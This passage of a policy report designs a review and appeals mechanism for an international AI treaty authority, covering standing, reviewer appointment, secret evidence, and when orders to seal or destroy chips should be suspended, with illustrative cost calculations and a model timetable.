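The Indian lawyer B. S. Chimni has warned that fair procedures can make unjust rules look legitimate. Brazil, for example, might get a fair hearing on whether it had exceeded a training limit that it had no part in setting. A review clause would not correct that inequality, but it could stop the council from applying the limit more strictly to Brazil than to states the council favors.

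Governments would also raise practical objections. The most serious is delay, because a government that has to wait for judges may bomb a suspected cluster instead. The operator can avoid this delay by obeying first and challenging the decision afterwards, provided that obeying does no permanent damage. Most of the difficulty in drafting the clause is in ensuring that it doesn't.

Leaks are harder to rule out. The file on a hidden cluster may reveal an informant, or describe training methods that the treaty forbids anyone to spread. On a council of fifteen governments, dozens of delegates and officials would probably have read parts of the file already, so three reviewers and an advocate would add little risk. This argument is less convincing for a council of two, where very few people would have seen the file. The reviewers and the advocate could also read the most sensitive papers on the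 premises of the service that supplied them.

A rich company might contest every order just to exhaust the authority's engineers. It would gain much less from this if its chips stayed out of use during the case. A single reviewer could also dismiss hopeless claims within two days and make the company pay the costs. Some time would still be wasted, as the seabed regulator's experience with NORI suggests, because even a company with a good claim may have tactical reasons for bringing it.

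The last worry is that great powers will ignore outside judges. In 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration against China over the South China Sea. China refused to take part and rejected the ruling when it lost in 2016. Russia also refused to take part when the Netherlands brought a case over the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship that Russian forces had seized with 30 people on board. But after an order from the law of the sea tribunal in November 2013, Russia let the crew leave within weeks, officially under an amnesty, and in 2019 it paid the Netherlands €2.7 million. A great power may reject a judgment in public and still settle the matter later. Drafters could let the United States and China exempt their disputes with each other from the clause and keep it for everyone else.

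### Who may complain

Limiting complaints to states is the easiest rule to negotiate. Governments would filter out weak claims, and the authority would deal only with ministries. But a government can drop a good claim, as it can in diplomatic protection, and an operator has better access to the facts than a government does and more reason to pursue the claim.

A rule that lets only the addressee of a decision file a complaint can also exclude the party the decision actually harms. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organization that would certify countries instead of firms. Other countries could then ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries. An exporter with a faultless safety record could lose its markets because its government had failed an audit, even though the decision never mentioned the exporter.

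The main objection to admitting everyone is time, since thousands of customers might depend on one data centre and a panel with a deadline of weeks could not hear them all. A workable clause could let states and addressees complain as of right, and admit others if a reviewer agreed that the order harmed them directly and seriously. These others could ask the panel to change the order's effects on them, for example by keeping a hospital's scanning program running, without reopening the question of whether the operator had broken the treaty. A public advocate funded by the authority could represent people without lawyers and combine similar claims.

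### Which decisions they may contest

With a closed list of reviewable decisions, governments know what they are signing, but the authority could avoid review by calling a shutdown a "technical recommendation" if recommendations were not on the list. A safer clause would use a general definition, which could cover any act that directly changes what someone may do with chips, models or research, and any failure to answer a request in time. For instance, if the authority did not answer a laboratory's request about a training run within 30 days, the laboratory could treat the silence as a refusal and contest it.

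The definition should include emergency measures. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an expert report, recommends procedures for suspending risky experiments, halting model deployment and freezing financial flows in a crisis. Officials take such measures quickly and with little information, so they are likely to make more mistakes than usual.

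Governments will still want exceptions. The clause can reasonably exclude the general level of the training limits and the choice of which site to investigate, since those depend on how much risk the members will accept and where the authority spends its effort. A recommendation to use force is a harder case. Few governments would let a panel decide whether a strike was wise, but they might let it decide beforehand whether the cluster existed and had done what the council alleged, because an error on either point would be catastrophic.

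### Who appoints the reviewers

If the executive council appointed the reviewers, it would probably share confidential information with them more readily, but everyone else would have little reason to trust them. Electing them by a vote of all the parties would give each party a say, but it would also bring regional bargaining. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the judges of the ICJ in separate votes, and the Council's permanent members have no veto.

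The World Internet Conference points to the WTO's dispute settlement as a model for AI disputes. But an AI treaty should not copy the WTO's consensus rule, which let the United States block appointments to the Appellate Body until it had no members left. If reviewers were appointed by majority vote, no single state could do this. The treaty could also keep reviewers in office until they are replaced, as the ICJ's Statute does for its judges.

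If a party fails to name an arbitrator, a deadline with a default appointment lets the case proceed. When China named no arbitrator in the South China Sea case, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appointed four of the five members, and the case went ahead. For an AI authority, even a few weeks' wait would be too long, so the parties should elect a standing roster in advance. The registry could then draw two lawyers and one engineer by lot within hours of a complaint, excluding nationals of the states involved. A lottery leaves little time for lobbying, but it may select an engineer who knows chip design when the dispute is about electricity meters. The panel should therefore be able to call in a neutral expert.

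Reviewers also need fairly long, non-renewable terms and a fixed share of the authority's budget. Otherwise a council that could not dismiss them might still leave them without staff.

### How closely they should look

A panel that checked only procedure would be quick and need to see little confidential information, but it could not help an operator whose electricity meter the inspectors had misread. A panel that decided everything afresh could correct that mistake. However, it would also replace the technical staff's judgement of how dangerous a model is with the opinion of its three members.

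The clause could set a different standard for each kind of question. Reviewers could decide afresh what happened, such as how many chips ran and for how long. They could intervene on how dangerous the activity was only if the authority had drawn a plainly wrong conclusion, as under the ILO tribunal's test. For the choice of measure, the clause could add a proportionality test, which the ILO tribunal's list lacks. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would require restrictions to be proportionate to the risk, defined as likelihood multiplied by severity, and otherwise to do as little damage as possible to goals such as innovation, privacy and liberty.

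#### Who has to prove what

Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. He recommends tests that would persuade the public, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil instead want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

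The choice of who bears the burden of proof could settle many cases in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute has stated that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, so a developer that had to prove safety would usually lose. An authority that had to prove danger would often lose too, because a model that answers difficult questions about biology may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon.

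A training limit avoids some of this difficulty, because the authority needs to prove only the size of the run. If the authority proves that, the developer can reasonably be required to show that an exception applies. Where the treaty depends on an estimate of risk, Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest following the most cautious figure within a reasonable range. Reviewers would then check whether the figure was within that range, which is easier than producing their own estimate.

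### How to handle secret evidence

The reviewers would have to keep secret how intelligence services found a site, and keep the operator's models and its customers' data from competitors.

The authority should first try to prove its case without secret evidence. Under Rule 70 of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, governments could give prosecutors confidential information solely as a lead. Prosecutors could not disclose it without the supplier's consent, but they could use it to find other evidence for the trial. An AI authority could likewise use a secret photograph to choose a site to inspect, then base its finding of breach on the logs that inspectors collected there. If the inspectors never got in, the authority would have no comparable evidence to rely on.

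Where the authority must rely on secret evidence, a security-cleared advocate can examine it on the operator's behalf. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security. After reading the secret file, the advocate normally may not discuss the case with the person whose interests she represents, in case she reveals something secret. Many special advocates have criticized this rule because it stops them from asking that person for an innocent explanation.

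The rule would cause even more trouble in a dispute about a data centre, where only the operator's engineers may know why electricity use rose at three in the morning. The advocate should therefore interview them at length before she opens the file, and a cleared engineer should help her read it. If she has more questions afterwards, the panel could pass them on after removing anything that would identify the source.

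The operator also needs a summary that it can answer itself. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. One of them knew of the evidence that large sums had passed through his bank account, but the government kept secret the evidence linking the money to terrorism. The judges held that he could not effectively challenge the allegation. By the same reasoning, the summary would have to explain why the authority thought the operator's electricity had gone into training, not just state that the operator had used a great deal of it. The summary could leave out how the electricity was measured.

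Sometimes the intelligence service that supplied the evidence will not allow even that much. The treaty could then let the secret evidence support a temporary measure, such as sealing the chips, but not their destruction. This would protect the service's source and give the authority time to look for evidence it could disclose.

A closed technical session would protect the operator's secrets. Engineers from both sides could meet a neutral expert at the sealed machines, rerun some of the disputed weather forecasts and compare the electricity used with the recorded amount. The panel would receive the results but not the operator's code. In the WTO disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, approved people could read the most sensitive company data only at secure sites, on computers with no network connection. The MIRI draft also provides for closed technical sessions, but the authority's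 own technical body would run them.

### When an order should wait

Suppose the authority orders an operator to surrender 10,000 chips for destruction, and the operator asks the panel to suspend the order during the review. The panel must weigh three quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the order is mistaken;
- *C* is the cost of complying during the review;
- *H* is the expected harm of suspending a correct order.

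If the order stands, the expected cost of a mistake is *pC*. If the panel suspends it, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*, because suspending the order is harmful only if the order was correct. Suspension is therefore justified only if

*pC* > (1 − *p*)*H*.

Rearranging gives a break-even point. The panel should suspend the order only if *p* is greater than *H* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

All sums here are illustrative. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 advanced chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost about $312 million. If each chip earns $2 an hour and replacing them takes six months, the operator also loses about $86 million in income. Destroying the chips before the review ends therefore makes *C* roughly $400 million. Sealing them for a 30-day review costs the operator about $14 million in income, or $15 million with guards. The table compares these costs for two values of *H*,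 in millions of dollars.

| Chance of a mistake (*p*) | *pC* if the chips are destroyed | *pC* if the chips are sealed | (1 − *p*)*H* if *H* is $50 million | (1 − *p*)*H* if *H* is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 1.5 | 45 | 900 |
| 30% | 120 | 4.5 | 35 | 700 |
| 75% | 300 | 11.25 | 12.5 | 250 |

If the authority insists on immediate destruction and the chance of a mistake is 30%, the panel should suspend the order when the harm is $50 million but not when it is $1 billion. If that chance is 75%, the panel should suspend the order in both cases. If the authority only seals the chips, the panel should let the order stand in all six cases. When *H* is $1 billion, the break-even chance of a mistake is 71% for destruction and over 98% for sealing.

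Sealing the machines also keeps the review meaningful, because it preserves them as evidence and lets an operator that wins get them back. If they were destroyed, the operator could receive only money. *C* should also include the hospital's losses, so letting its program run on a few supervised chips would lower *C* further.

#### Where the numbers would come from

Past reversal rates can give a starting value for *p*, but they vary widely. The UN Secretariat's evaluation office reversed the decision in fewer than 3% of staff requests in 2023, whereas about two thirds of the sanctions Ombudsperson's cases ended in removal from the list. Neither figure measures mistakes exactly, since some wronged employees settle and some of the removed listings were correct when the committee made them. An AI panel would need a few dozen cases to produce a useful rate of its own.

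*H* is more easily abused. If suspending an order carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, *H* would be $100 billion. Even an order to destroy the chips would then stand unless the panel was more than 99.6% sure it was a mistake. An authority could win every case by naming a large enough catastrophe. Reviewers should therefore count only harm that could result from the suspension, and the authority should have to explain how these particular chips could cause that harm while the order was suspended.

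A panel that can rule in three days can justify a pause in destruction far more often than one that needs a month. If the $1 billion of expected harm builds up evenly over 30 days, a three-day suspension risks only $100 million. Destroying the chips still costs $400 million, so the break-even chance of a mistake falls from 71% to 20%. This does not apply if a forbidden training run would finish during those three days.

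#### Whether the seals would hold

The table is based on the assumption that sealed chips are harmless. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that international proposals depend on mechanisms such as on-chip metering and hardware-enabled enforcement, which do not yet exist "at governance grade". For now, inspectors would have to cut the power, remove the network cables and post guards, or move the chips to a warehouse in a neutral country.

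Small differences in the seals' reliability could matter when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose *H* is $100 billion and the chance of a mistake is 30%. If the seals have a 1% chance of failing completely, the expected harm is $700 million, far more than the roughly $115 million that sealing is expected to save by avoiding wrongful destruction. On these figures the authority should destroy the chips at once. If the chance of failure is only 0.1%, the expected harm falls to $70 million and sealing is the better choice. Governments that want orders to be reviewable therefore have a practical reason to pay for reliable seals.

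### Remedies and compensation

Annulling an order over a procedural fault, such as a missed deadline, might release a dangerous cluster. It would be safer for the panel to send the decision back to the council, keep the seals in place and allow ten days for a correction. The operator would gain little if the council then reached the same decision with better paperwork, but that would not necessarily be unjust. If the authority had the facts wrong, the panel should be able to annul the order and return the chips.

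An excessive measure calls for an intermediate remedy. The treaty could list milder options, such as running the cluster under outside supervision, and let the panel choose one. The Seabed Disputes Chamber cannot substitute its own discretion for that of the International Seabed Authority, and governments would probably resist giving an AI panel that power. They might accept it more readily if the council wrote the list and kept it short.

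Compensation should depend on whether the order was wrong in substance. An operator that had trained a forbidden model should not be compensated just because the council sent a notice late. In the illustrative case, the authority would owe about $15 million for a month of wrongful sealing and $400 million for wrongful destruction. It could probably cover the first amount from a levy on registered chips, but a few awards for destruction might bankrupt it.

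Payment can also encourage cooperation. During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, the British government slaughtered animals on infected farms and healthy ones on neighbouring farms, and paid farmers more than £1 billion in compensation. Owners who expect a fair price have less reason to hide their animals or AI chips. But valuations rose during the epidemic, so an AI treaty should fix its compensation formula in advance, such as average rental prices over the three months before the order. A state that knowingly supplied false information to trigger the order should repay the fund.

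### A model timetable

The timetable below is this report's own construction, for an order to surrender chips. It counts from the moment the operator receives the order.

| Time | Step | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The authority gives its reasons and a summary of the evidence | The operator stops work at once and inspectors seal the machines |
| Hour 24 | The operator files its objection; the registry draws three reviewers and assigns a cleared advocate | They stay sealed |
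| Day 2 | One reviewer dismisses hopeless claims and hears urgent requests from others | A few may run the hospital's program under supervision |
| Day 5 | The panel gives a provisional ruling on the council's powers, the procedure and the credibility of the evidence | They stay sealed, run under supervision or return to normal use |
| Days 6–20 | The panel examines secret evidence and holds a closed technical session | The provisional ruling applies |
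| Day 30 | The panel gives its full ruling | The operator gets them back or surrenders them |
| Day 37 | The panel's deadline for correcting obvious errors expires | The authority may destroy them if it has won |
| Day 90 | The panel decides on compensation | No change |

Other bodies have worked this quickly. At the Olympic Games, a special division of the Court of Arbitration for Sport aims to decide disputes within 24 hours. In 1997, the law of the sea tribunal decided its first case in three weeks, ordering Guinea to release the oil tanker *Saiga* in return for a financial guarantee. Both usually deal with narrower questions than what 10,000 chips have been computing, so an AI panel would need the logs and a neutral expert ready from the first day. A fast ruling also does not ensure prompt compliance, since Guinea kept the tanker for almost three more months.

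The treaty must also specify what happens if the panel has not ruled by day 30. The chips could stay sealed, since automatic release would reward an operator for obstructing the technical session. But indefinite sealing would reward the authority for withholding its file, so the authority could pay rent for the chips from day 31, which would come to $480,000 a day in the illustrative case. An operator that caused the delay would lose the rent. If there was still no ruling by day 45, the President of the ICJ could appoint new reviewers from the roster, who would have two weeks to rule.
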